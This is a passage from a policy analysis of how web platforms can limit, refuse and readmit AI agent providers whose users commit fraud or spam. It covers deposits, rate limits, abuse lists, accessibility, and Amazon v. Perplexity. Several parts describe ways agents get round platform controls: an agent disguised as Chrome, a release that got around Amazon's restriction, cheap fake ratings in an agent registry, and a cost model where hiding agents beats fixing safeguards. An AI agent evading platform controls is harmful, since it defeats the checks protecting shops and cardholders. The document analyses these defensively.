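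The remedy is for established players to treat newcomers badly some of the time, so that players lose something by starting again. Friedman and Resnick call this paying your dues. In their game, if a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, the dues reduce the players' combined payoff to about 5 per cent below what full cooperation would yield. They prove that no stable arrangement does much better once a few players make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble. Online traders already used versions of this. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and among people who traded playing cards online, the person without a reputation had to send his card first.

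Platforms face this fresh-identity problem because an operator can replace its domain for a few dollars. If a shop treats unknown domains better than it treats provider B, B can switch to a new domain. How a platform treats newcomers therefore limits how severely it can punish anyone. A platform can reduce this problem by carrying B's record over to any new name that shares its owners, staff or servers, as the FCC tries to do with phone companies, but B can hide those links with some effort.

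A probation period should require a minimum number of days as well as a minimum number of sessions. A large operator could send 12,000 sessions in an afternoon, weeks before the first cardholder disputes a charge.

A provider can also behave well until it has trust worth abusing. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that gets more business as its reputation grows, which also increases the amount it could steal. At any time, it can take part of the money it holds, abandon its name and start again. It stays honest only if the future business it would lose, plus the cost of starting again, exceeds what it can take at once. The model is theoretical and uses no data from real markets, and a provider that lets its monitoring lapse is a less extreme case than an agent that steals. But the model suggests that a platform should raise a provider's allowance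 gradually and keep the amount at risk below what the provider would lose by misbehaving.

Friedman and Resnick considered two ways to avoid treating newcomers with suspicion. One is to charge a fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poor honest users. The other is to have an intermediary give each person one permanent name per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't know which name belongs to whom.

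Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose something similar for AI agents. A vetting body checks an operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company, and issues a credential. The agent can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential and has not already used it to enrol there in the current period, without revealing its operator. The site can limit how much each agent does, but it cannot ban a particular operator or keep a record of that operator's conduct. It would have to judge the vetting body instead, much as browsers judge certificate authorities. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that one operator can collect several credentials if registration is cheap and the checks are lax.

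### From rate limits to full refusal

The mildest response to a provider that a platform doesn't trust is a rate limit. If a shop accepts at most 20 orders a day from a new provider and loses $60 on each fraudulent one, it can lose at most $1,200 a day. A rate limit doesn't change the share of abusive orders, and it makes honest customers wait. It suits new providers, whose abuse rate is unknown, better than a provider with a known high abuse rate.

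A platform can also ask the customer to confirm an action. The request has to reach her through a channel her agent doesn't control, because an agent that reads her email can also read a code sent there. Confirmation works well against an agent that has misunderstood its instructions or been misled by a malicious web page. It doesn't stop a user committing card fraud, because he will confirm his own order. To stop him, the platform has to ask the cardholder through her bank.

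Deposits and liability agreements come next, and they make the provider pay for its users' abuse. At 40 abusive sessions per 10,000, provider B's 50,000 monthly sessions cost the shop about $12,000 a month. Disputes can arrive months later, so the deposit could cover three months of losses, or about $36,000. If B agreed to repay each confirmed fraud and the shop still spent $5 handling it, the loss per abusive session, L, would fall from $60 to $5, and the limit would rise from 83 to about 909 abusive sessions per 10,000.

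Such agreements need someone to decide which cases count as fraud, and Friedman and Resnick note that bonds need a central authority for this reason. The shop shouldn't decide alone, since it would be paid for every case it found. The outcome of a card dispute is a reasonable substitute for the shop's judgment, but spam has no equivalent. A shop that gets its money back also has less reason to check orders itself. Gatta and colleagues find that a stake discourages cheating but raises the cost of honest operation, which hurts small providers most. A hobby forum also can't negotiate terms with an AI company the way a large retailer can.

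For provider B, the break-even sum supports refusal by action, which works best when the platform separates actions by how easily it can undo them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that tasks with irreversible effects, such as a financial trade or a deleted database, call for stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. They are writing about whom to trust with a task, but the reasoning also applies to platforms because L is smaller for an action the platform can reverse. A shop can make B's orders more reversible by holding them for a day before dispatch, so that it can cancel any the bank flags in the meantime.

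Traffic filters already support a rough version of this. Lee and Becker describe how Cloudflare classifies bots by activity, with checkout on a user's behalf as a separate category from other agent activity. For domains that have joined since mid-September 2026, Cloudflare blocks agents by default on pages that carry ads. That default protects advertising revenue, but a site owner could use the same controls against abuse. The controls sort bots, not the steps within a visit, so the shop still has to guard its own account page.

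A platform that weighs the benefits and costs of each kind of access will seldom have reason to refuse all of a provider's traffic. An agent that reads a price list earns a shop little but costs it almost nothing, so even a provider whose users commit a lot of fraud can usually keep that access. Refusing everything makes sense when the provider's agents are attacking the site, when the provider disguises its traffic to get around narrower limits, or when the platform cannot separate risky actions from safe ones.

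### Notice and restoration

A provider needs to know about abuse to fix it, so a useful notice to B would give the count (200 abusive sessions out of 50,000), the limit it has reached or is approaching, and the time, order number and account code for a sample of the cases. It would also set a deadline and state what happens if nothing changes. Each day of notice loses the shop money and could give a dishonest provider time to set up under a new name, so the shop should block the sensitive action first and send the notice afterwards. For browsing and buying, where B is still within the limit, the shop can wait before blocking.

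Thirty days is a reasonable deadline for a provider to fix ordinary carelessness. Many of that month's disputes will arrive after the deadline, so the shop can look at faster signs, such as whether the accounts it reported are still placing orders. When criminals are already exploiting a fault, it is appropriate to act without notice, as browser makers did with DigiNotar.

Restoring a permission is harder, because a provider that can't perform an action can't show that its users would now behave. The shop has to let some traffic through as a trial. Suppose the shop lets B's agents change account details again for a trial of 12,000 sessions. If B's rate is still 40 per 10,000, the trial will produce about 48 frauds and cost $96,000. Stopping at the third fraud would end the trial after about 750 sessions and limit the loss to $6,000, which B's deposit could cover. But over the full 12,000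 sessions, even a provider as good as A would reach three frauds about 43 per cent of the time. A third fraud should therefore pause the trial for a review, and B should still be able to regain the permission.

The platform can also set terms for the restored access. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank describe each AI agent it runs in a profile of testable claims. The profile states how independently the agent acts, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. It expires after a fixed period, or sooner if something important changes, such as the model or the tools. An institution can write the profile from its own evidence, test the agent against it, or have an independent assessor run the tests.

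The proposal is a working draft for banks' own agents, but it would suit a provider that a platform readmits after refusing it. The shop could list the actions it has restored and require B to report changes that would call for a new review, such as a decision to drop identity checks for new users. It could also set an end date, so that nobody has to remember to review the permission.

### Unsigned traffic

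These limits will fail if a provider can escape them by not signing its traffic. Suppose the shop also receives 950,000 unsigned sessions a month, almost all from people, with 5 abusive sessions per 10,000. If B stopped signing, its 50,000 sessions would raise the rate among unsigned sessions only to about 7 per 10,000, and the shop might not notice. The shop must therefore treat unsigned traffic no better than signed traffic from a distrusted provider.

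At present, an agent often gets more access by hiding its identity. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 and changed only the name that the visitor declared. Of these sites, 21 per cent refused a visitor that called itself ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches a page for a user, while 5.7 per cent refused an unknown bot and 0.5 per cent refused a visitor that called itself Firefox. When the same program claimed to be Chrome, between 61 and 69 per cent of the refusals of declared AI agents disappeared, depending on the network it used.

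This is partly a reaction to impostors. The researchers' program had no way to prove that it was ChatGPT or any other company's agent. They then had Anthropic's real fetching tool request 180 pages that their imitation of it had been denied. The real tool, which works from addresses that Anthropic publishes, obtained 77 per cent of them. Proof of identity therefore seems to help a good deal, at least for one well-known company. The test covered only public pages, so it doesn't show how sites treat agents that log in or buy things.

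In Friedman and Resnick's model, once players can obtain a permanent name, everyone distrusts players who use a replaceable one, and soon nobody uses replaceable names. A shop can't distrust all unsigned traffic in this way, because its human customers don't sign their requests. But it can set a separate rule for each action. Anyone may read prices. An unsigned session that looks automated can place an order only if the customer confirms it. To change account details, every unsigned visitor, human or not, has to use a passkey, a login key on the customer's own device that requires them to touch or look at it. The passkey check takes an honest person a few seconds and stops most agents.

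| Action | Provider A | New provider that signs | Provider B | Unsigned session that looks automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read prices | Open | Rate limit | Rate limit | Rate limit, no higher than B's |
| Place an order | Open | 20 a day, rising with its record | Open, with a deposit | Customer confirms each order |
| Change account details | Open | Customer does it with a passkey | Customer does it with a passkey | Customer does it with a passkey |

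The scheme depends on spotting automated sessions, which is difficult when an agent runs in the customer's own browser. But missing one does the least harm where detection would otherwise matter most, because the passkey rule applies to everyone.

### Own records and shared lists

A platform's own records cover the relevant action and use its own definition of abuse, but the sample is small. If 40 shops each receive 300 clean sessions from a new provider, none can conclude much alone, but together they have the 12,000 sessions that the stricter limit requires.

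Pooling abuse reports helps more when the same offenders appear on several platforms. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues studied 45 million network addresses that abused six Google services over two weeks in April 2015. An average service could have blocked 14 per cent of its abuse by using the other services' reports. The figure was highest for fake accounts, at up to 43 per cent. But 62 per cent of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic, and 66 per cent were abusive for only one day. Thomas and colleagues concluded that services should not simply block listed addresses and that entries must expire.

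A list of providers would go out of date more slowly than a list of home network addresses, because a provider's name changes less often. Grouping innocent users with abusive ones would be a bigger problem, though, because a provider has many more users than an address does. The platforms sharing the list would also need to agree on what counts as abuse. Five new accounts in an hour might be treated as an attack on one site and as a family signing up on another.

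The IETF's *Reputation Services (repute)* (2011) working group set out to standardise how one organisation reports another's reputation, starting with email. Its charter let publishers decide how to calculate scores and recipients decide how to respond to them. That division still looks sensible, since a bank and a recipe site shouldn't react alike to the same report. The charter also planned a document on transparency and redress for those listed.

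Current proposals for agents address parts of this problem. The October 2026 draft by Guerreiro and colleagues defines a format for lists of signing agents, which anyone could publish on a public file server. The entries are the operators' own descriptions of their agents, so a list would not show a provider's record. *AGTP-TRUST* (Hood, 2026) sketches a numerical trust score for agents, based partly on past behaviour and reputation among peers.

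A shared reputation register for agents already exists, but its ratings are easy to manipulate. ERC-8004, which launched in January 2026, lets people register agents on public blockchains and lets others rate them. Xiong, Li and colleagues examined it on three blockchains up to mid-May in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). Owners can't rate their own agents directly, but they can get around this by opening a second account. At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever used the agent. A single rating, costing between a quarter of a cent and six cents, was enough to push a typical agent's score above 90 out of 100.

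Xiong and colleagues flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated because their accounts had received their first money from a common source. This evidence is circumstantial, since strangers can fund their accounts from the same exchange, but the attack is clearly cheap. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey since updated, found that by September 2026 a single account had written every rating in the register's copy on another blockchain, Gnosis.

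The usual remedies try to make ratings harder to manipulate. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment or task, capping what any one reviewer can contribute, and using the median score so that a few extreme ratings change little. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends linking every agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to one person. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from payments instead of reviews, and counts a payment only if a chain of other payments connects it to sellers the buyer already trusts. In a test with simulated attackers on records of 66 million payments, manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers cost the attackers 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent in total.

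Even if these ratings were honest, they would measure the wrong thing for a platform. They record whether an agent's customers were satisfied, and a fraudster may be delighted with an agent that opens fifty false accounts. A useful list would collect reports from the platforms that agents visit, with an order number or account code for each case and the total number of sessions. It would still need a check on false reports, since a retailer with its own shopping agent has a reason to make a rival's agent look bad. A platform can reasonably watch a provider more closely after a bad report, and wait for its own evidence before refusing anything.

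### Judging behaviour alone

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that platforms should ignore the provider altogether and give an agent the same access as the person it represents. An agent should be able to read any page open to anonymous visitors and should inherit any subscription its user has paid for. Sites would rate-limit agents by default, raise the limits for agents a customer has authorised, and block only malicious behaviour. Agents would still identify themselves and declare their purpose, but sites would not treat them worse because of their identity.

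If a platform judges traffic only by its behaviour, it needs no records on companies, newcomers don't have to build a reputation first, and careful customers don't suffer for other people's fraud. This approach also works on agents that never sign their requests.

A platform that ignores the provider often has too little evidence to judge a single session. Suppose that a new delivery address turns up ten times as often in abusive sessions as in honest ones. About 20 in 10,000 of provider A's sessions with a new address would be abusive, well below the ordinary limit of 83, compared with about 386 in 10,000 of B's. If the two send equal traffic, a shop that ignores the provider sees a combined rate of about 206 and refuses both, although A's customers are almost all honest. A policy meant to spare innocent people can therefore end up refusing more of them. With a different mix of traffic,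 the shop might accept both and lose money on B's.

Strong evidence of abuse makes the provider irrelevant to whether the shop should stop a session. For example, trying one card number after another might be a thousand times as common in abuse as in honest shopping. About one in six sessions from A that did this would then be abusive, and four in five from B. Both shares are far above the limit, so the shop should stop such sessions from either provider. The provider matters most for sessions that look slightly odd, and for sensitive actions with a limit so low that even a session with nothing odd about it can be too risky.

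Agents are also making behaviour harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues note that an agent's model can solve the puzzles sites use to tell people from programs. No single site can detect abuse that a user spreads thinly across hundreds of sites.

Bandara and colleagues' rule is a good one for public pages, where an abusive visit does little harm and the platform can stop it partway through. It is much less convincing for a payment or a password change, where the platform may not learn that a session was abusive until the money is gone.

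## Who is hurt when a whole provider is refused, and what does the law allow?

A platform that refuses everything from a provider mostly turns away honest people. If the shop in the earlier example refused all 50,000 of provider B's monthly sessions, of which 200 are abusive, it would lose 249 honest sessions for every abusive one it stopped. An honest session is worth $0.50 to the shop and $0.50 to the customer, while an abusive one costs the shop $60 and other people another $60. Counting everyone affected, the refusal would save $24,000 a month and cost $49,800.

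Even allowing for customers who would place the order themselves, the agent's value varies widely around the $0.50 average. Most customers save only a few minutes by using it, but for a customer who cannot use the site without help, it is worth as much as the purchase.

### Who gets caught

Many disabled people are in that position. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind user, depends on the site to label its buttons and images. In 2025 WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, ran automated checks on the home pages of a million popular sites and found faults on 94.8 per cent of them. Many are minor, but some stop a customer from checking out. An agent that works from a picture of the page can often press an unlabelled button. Platforms that respond to agents with human-verification puzzles add another barrier, since blind people struggle with many of those too.

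In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled customers. In 2019 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, applied the Act to the website and app of Domino's Pizza. Courts do not appear to have decided whether a shop that bans agents must make an exception for a blind customer.

People who browse through Tor have long lost access to websites because of other users' abuse. Tor hides users' network addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, so a website sees only the address of the last computer, the exit, which many people share. In *Do You See What I See?* (2016), Khattak, Fifield and colleagues requested the home pages of the 1,000 most popular websites through every exit and found that 3.67 per cent of the sites blocked Tor users or gave them a worse service.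 In a wider scan, at least 1.3 million internet addresses that normally accepted web connections refused those from Tor. Some sites blocked Tor deliberately, while others had automatic filters that responded to one person's abuse by blocking everyone on the same exit.

The study understates the problem because it counted only blocks on home pages. A year later, Singh and colleagues loaded sites in a full browser and found worse treatment on about a fifth of the 500 most popular.

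Internet providers that are short of IP addresses also put many customers behind one. In *One IP address, many users*, published in October 2025, Cloudflare's researchers compared more than 200,000 shared addresses with ordinary ones. Websites' rate limits hit the shared addresses three times as often, although the traffic from them was no more automated. Sharing is most common in poorer regions, which received few addresses in the internet's early years, so a rule applied to IP addresses falls hardest on people there, even if it isn't based on location.

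Unlike a Tor exit or a shared address, an AI agent's operator holds its users' accounts and can ban the abusive ones. The volunteer who runs a Tor exit cannot tell which user caused the trouble, so putting pressure on him achieves nothing. Refusing all of an AI operator's traffic hurts innocent users too, but it might push the operator to ban the abusers. If the operator also gives the platform a code for each account, the platform has much less reason to refuse everyone else.

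Someone who runs a downloaded model on her own computer doesn't have that option. A site that admits only providers it knows will exclude her however carefully she behaves. It will also exclude a student or two-person start-up whose agent sends too little traffic to build a track record. Under the graded scheme, they could all at least read prices and place orders that the customer confirms.

### Safety as a pretext

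A platform that offers its own agent can gain customers by calling a rival's agent unsafe. When Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, it had an AI assistant, Rufus, and a tool called Buy For Me (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*). It has since put an assistant in its main search bar (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*). Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

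Amazon objected to Muse partly on security grounds, because Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, it also objected that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. That is mainly a commercial loss, though Amazon presents it as a worse experience for the customer. A company with a commercial motive can still be right about the danger, so outsiders do better to examine the rule than to guess at the motive.

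A safety rule should name a harm and a threshold in advance, such as a maximum number of confirmed frauds per 10,000 orders, so that a provider can work out whether it complies. Publishing a rule does little to show that it is about safety, because a shop could openly ban agents that skip its sponsored listings while its own agent met the rule.

The platform should also hold its own agents to the rule. Amazon told the trial judge in January 2026 that its shopping bot differed from Perplexity's and that the comparison was a distraction (Mealey's, 2026, *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots*). That is partly fair, since Amazon knows when its own assistant is at work in its own store. Amazon's Buy For Me is a closer comparison because it buys from other companies' websites. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, its spokeswoman said that such applications should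 "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". But in January 2026, CNBC reported complaints from small shops that Amazon had listed their goods through its tools without asking. Amazon replied that it removes any shop that asks. Meta had refused Amazon's own request to be removed, so Amazon is not simply being hypocritical. Still, it does not ask shops for permission first, and a small shop may not know that it has to object.

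An appeal matters most when the platform competes with the provider. The people who decide it should not work for the team that sells the rival agent, and they should say what would change the decision. Muse's signatures offer a way to test Amazon's refusal. If Muse began signing all its requests and Amazon still refused it, the lack of identification could not have been the whole reason.

### The argument over gatekeepers

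Even a platform with no agent to sell may strengthen the companies that already dominate, because it will recognise their names. This concern has come up throughout the IETF's work on Web Bot Auth. RFC 9518, a 2023 document by IETF veteran Mark Nottingham, defines centralisation as one or a few parties gaining exclusive power to observe, control or profit from some function of the internet.

Supporters of signing can point out that the standard has no central registry, while the existing alternative, a list of approved network addresses, favours companies rich enough to own blocks of addresses.

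Critics argue that sites must still decide which signed names to trust after checking a signature, so they will rely on somebody's list, and a few traffic-filtering companies are best placed to write it. *The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers*, an essay that appeared soon after Cloudflare announced its signed agents in August 2025, objected that one company's approved list was the wrong answer to a problem an open protocol could solve. A site that starts checking signatures to stop abuse can also use them later to charge or exclude whomever it likes. Nottingham's draft on use cases for bot authentication covers controlling access and showing bots different content as well as stopping floods of requests.

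Both sides seem right about the part they describe. The signing format is open, and the working group avoided creating an official judge of operators by leaving reputation out of its charter. But somebody will still judge them, and the group has no say over who. Cloudflare's default settings affect a small operator far more than the wording of the standard does. The anonymous credentials that Rescorla and Barnes proposed would only move the power to judge operators to whoever issues the credentials.

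Google's abandoned 2023 proposal, Web Environment Integrity, would have had devices send websites proof that their browsers were genuine. Its designers considered withholding that proof from a small random share of genuine visits, so that a site refusing everyone without it would also turn away real visitors. This idea is worth reviving. A large filtering company could admit a small random share of traffic from unknown operators to low-risk pages, which would also give newcomers a way to build a record.

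### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The leading American case began with a technical block. Amazon (2025) told Perplexity in a letter of 31 October 2025 that it had found Comet's agent in its store that August, disguised as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon restricted its access. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the restriction.

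Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial. She wrote that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a Ninth Circuit case about a company that kept using Facebook after being told to stop. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order on 17 March, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

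On 4 August a panel of the same court set the injunction aside, relying on how Comet works. The agent runs in the customer's browser, takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The customer's computer then contacts Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and that the agent is a tool, so it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in.

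The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon argued that the agent might not choose the best product or price, but the judges considered this harm abstract, and Amazon's evidence of a cybersecurity risk was limited. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

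Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. It argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026), and that the panel should have deferred to Judge Chesney's findings of fact. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Proving that could matter a great deal, because the judges limited their holding to the facts then before them.

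### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling addressed the likely outcome of two claims, and the case continues. The judges expressly left aside other claims, including tort (a civil wrong such as interference with property). According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the result might change for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers communicate directly with the website. Muse runs on Meta's cloud, so Meta cannot rely on the reasoning that protected Perplexity.

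The ruling may even have worsened customers' legal position. If the customer is the one who enters the site, the site may pursue the customer. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He also warns that if more sites restrict access by contract, people could accidentally break the law during ordinary internet use. A shop seems unlikely to sue its own customers, but it could easily close their accounts.

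The case did not test whether a platform may block an agent by technical means. Amazon asked a court to keep Perplexity out and lost, but nobody asked the judges to make Amazon grant it access. A platform can therefore still filter agents, although it has less help from the hacking laws when an agent on the customer's own machine gets through.

Courts have occasionally ordered a site to stop blocking a company. hiQ Labs, which analysed public LinkedIn profiles for employers, won a preliminary order in 2017 requiring LinkedIn to remove its technical barriers, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it for a second time in 2022. hiQ would probably have gone out of business without the data, and it had a plausible claim that LinkedIn was wrongfully interfering with its contracts. Later that year, however, the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the companies settled on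 terms that favoured LinkedIn. The case also concerned public pages, so a provider that demanded access to password-protected accounts would have a much harder argument.

### Lawsuits by blocked companies

Email senders have sued over blocklists for two decades, usually with little success. In 2006 e360, an Illinois marketing company, sued Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, based in Britain, withdrew from the case, arguing that the American court had no authority over it, and the court awarded e360 $11.7 million by default. An appeals court threw out that sum in 2007, the trial judge awarded $27,002 in 2010, and in 2011 the appeals court reduced it to $3 because e360 had not proved its losses. No judge decided whether the listing was fair, so the case is better evidence that damage is hard to prove than that blocklist operators have a right to list senders.

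e360 did worse against Comcast, an internet provider that had refused its mail. The judge ruled in 2008 that Comcast was protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services that act in good faith to restrict material they consider objectionable.

That protection is limited when the two companies compete. Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell software that removes malicious programs, and in 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began flagging Enigma's products as "potentially unwanted". In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. Enigma still had to prove that Malwarebytes had acted unlawfully. In 2023 the same court let Enigma pursue a false-advertising claim over the words "malicious" and "threat", because such statements can be proven true or false, but it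 treated "potentially unwanted" as an opinion.

A platform that refuses a rival's agent faces similar risks, which depend partly on what it says about the agent. It can safely tell provider B that 200 of its 50,000 sessions were abusive, if the count is right, but it risks a lawsuit if it tells customers that B's agent is malicious. It is also unclear how far Section 230 applies here, since the law covers restricting "material", a word that clearly fits a spam post but fits an order for a car seat less well.

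### Refusing together

American antitrust law gives a single company wide freedom to choose its business partners, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to make even monopolists deal with rivals. The main exception is narrow. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a dominant ski company lost the case after it ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller competitor, apparently to hurt that competitor.

Agreements among companies to refuse someone are much riskier, even when they target real misconduct. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941 and held that the wrongfulness of copying was no defence. Since 1985, the Court has examined the effects of some joint refusals before condemning them, particularly when the group does not control something its targets need to compete. A handful of hobby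 forums would probably pass that test, but a group of the largest retailers, some with their own agents, might not.

Sharing information is legally safer than agreeing on a response. American cement makers exchanged reports on builders who abused their contracts by ordering more cement than a job required. In 1925 the Supreme Court found this lawful because the makers had not agreed on how to treat those builders. By the same reasoning, forty shops could pool their counts of sessions and frauds, provided each decides for itself what to do about provider B. A shared list that recommends a response, or penalises members who ignore it, starts to look like the dress designers' agreement. A filtering company's default setting falls in between, because one company chooses it but thousands of sites apply it unless they change it.

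### European rules

European law requires more explanation from platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, online intermediaries must apply their terms objectively and proportionately. Larger online platforms must also give reasons when they remove content or suspend an account, and must hear complaints. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for posts and listings, so a seller whose listings are removed has clearer rights than a shopper whose agent is refused. The agent's provider may have no rights under these rules.

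Competition law further limits dominant companies. Google had kept an app for finding electric-car chargers out of Android Auto, its software for car screens. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company can break competition law by shutting an app out of a platform it built for others to use, unless opening it would endanger the platform's security or integrity or is technically impossible. A shop's website is not obviously such a platform, but the ruling shows that a company that relies on security as a justification has to substantiate it. In a similar dispute, Meta barred general-purpose AI chatbots other than its own from WhatsApp's business service, saying they strained its systems. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while it investigated.

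Banking has the most developed rule. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must let licensed companies access a customer's payment account with the customer's consent. It may refuse a company only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must normally tell the customer why, report the refusal to the regulator, and restore access once the reasons no longer apply. This comes close to a legal code for deciding which providers to trust, but it works because a regulator has already checked the company before it asks for access. An AI company without a licence cannot rely on this rule, and a European bank may refuse its agents much as JPMorgan does.

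## Would refusals make AI providers strengthen their safeguards?

Refusals would probably push a large AI provider to do more to prevent fraud and spam if the platforms that refuse its traffic receive a big share of it, accept it again when the provider's record improves, and usually notice when the provider disguises its agents. Few platforms meet those conditions today. Even if they did, refusals would do little to reduce misuse that never reaches a platform.

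### How AI agents compare with the four precedents

The four precedents differ in ways that seem to affect how well their penalties work.

| | Can others identify the source? | Can they prove fault? | How few parties decide? | How easily can the punished party hide or return? | Did conduct improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email networks | Yes, by address and usually by domain | They can count spam but not see the sender's controls | Thousands, though a few mailbox companies matter most | Spammers easily, established networks hardly at all | Some of the worst senders improved under publicity; the evidence on blocking is anecdotal |
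| Certificate authorities | Yes, from every certificate | Often, from public logs | Four browser makers | Hardly at all | Removed authorities left the business; the effect on others is unclear |
| Card-accepting banks | Yes, from every payment | Yes, by counting frauds and disputes | A few card networks | Banks with difficulty, merchants through another bank or company | Banks closed accounts, but most sellers found another bank |
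| Phone carriers | For about half of calls, from a signature | Slowly, by tracing calls back | One regulator | Easily, under a new company name | No clear effect on unwanted calls |
| AI agents | Only if the operator signs | They can count fraud but must infer weak controls | Thousands of sites, and a few traffic-filtering companies | Easily, by not signing or by using a new domain | Nobody knows yet |

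Certificate authorities have the most favourable conditions in the table and the most decisive outcomes. The phone system has a single regulator that can order every carrier in the country to refuse a company, yet its results are among the weakest, probably because the owners of a removed carrier can file again under another name. Concentrated power doesn't seem to make up for identities that are easy to replace. Four such different cases can't settle this, but the pattern fits the theory of cheap pseudonyms.

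Refusals put less pressure on AI providers when many platforms decide separately whom to block, as with email, and when a blocked provider can easily change its name, as in the phone system. Both conditions apply to AI agents, but the best-known companies can't change names so easily. Meta would lose most of the customers its name attracts if it relaunched Muse under an unknown one, so it could only hide by leaving requests unsigned.

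A provider's size also affects whether it gives in to refusals. *Security Economics and European Policy*, by Anderson, Böhme and colleagues, reports that small and medium-sized internet providers had a reason to find their customers' infected computers, because other networks might stop exchanging traffic with a provider that sent a lot of spam. Large providers faced no such threat, and some sent much more spam. In a survey the paper cites, 41 per cent of internet providers thought they should clean up infected machines, 30 per cent disagreed and the rest were unsure. Similarly, a small shop may refuse an AI start-up's agents but hesitate to turn away everyone who uses ChatGPT.

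### Fixing, hiding or accepting the loss

Suppose a provider's agents make 100 million sessions a year, and the provider earns $0.10 on each. Some platforms decide that its abuse rate is too high. They receive a share s of its sessions and refuse half of those, perhaps the ones that involve orders or account changes. The provider loses

100 million × s × ½ × $0.10 = $5 million × s

The provider can spend $2 million a year on monitoring and complaint handling, which lowers its abuse rate enough for the platforms to readmit it. It can instead spend $1 million disguising its agents as ordinary browsers, or accept the loss. That loss is $5 million × s, where s is the share of its sessions that go to enforcing platforms, so fixing the problem costs less than accepting the loss only when s is over 40 per cent.

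Platforms will still recognise and refuse some hidden traffic. If s is 50 per cent, accepting the refusals costs the provider $2.5 million. Hiding the traffic costs $1 million plus whatever part of that $2.5 million the provider still loses. Fixing the safeguards costs $2 million, so it is cheaper than hiding only if the provider still loses more than 40 per cent of the $2.5 million.

| Share of sessions at enforcing platforms | Cost of accepting the loss | Cost of fixing | Hiding is cheapest if hidden traffic suffers |
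|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $0.5 million | $2 million | Never cheapest |
| 30 per cent | $1.5 million | $2 million | Under 33 per cent of the loss |
| 50 per cent | $2.5 million | $2 million | Under 40 per cent of the loss |
| 100 per cent | $5 million | $2 million | Under 20 per cent of the loss |

When the share is between 20 and 40 per cent, hiding can be the provider's cheapest option, but fixing never is. Partial enforcement by platforms could therefore lead providers to disguise more of their traffic without improving their safeguards. If Cloudflare's customers received a fifth of this provider's sessions, roughly their share of web domains, and only they enforced, the provider would lose $1 million, which is no more than the cost of hiding and half the cost of fixing.

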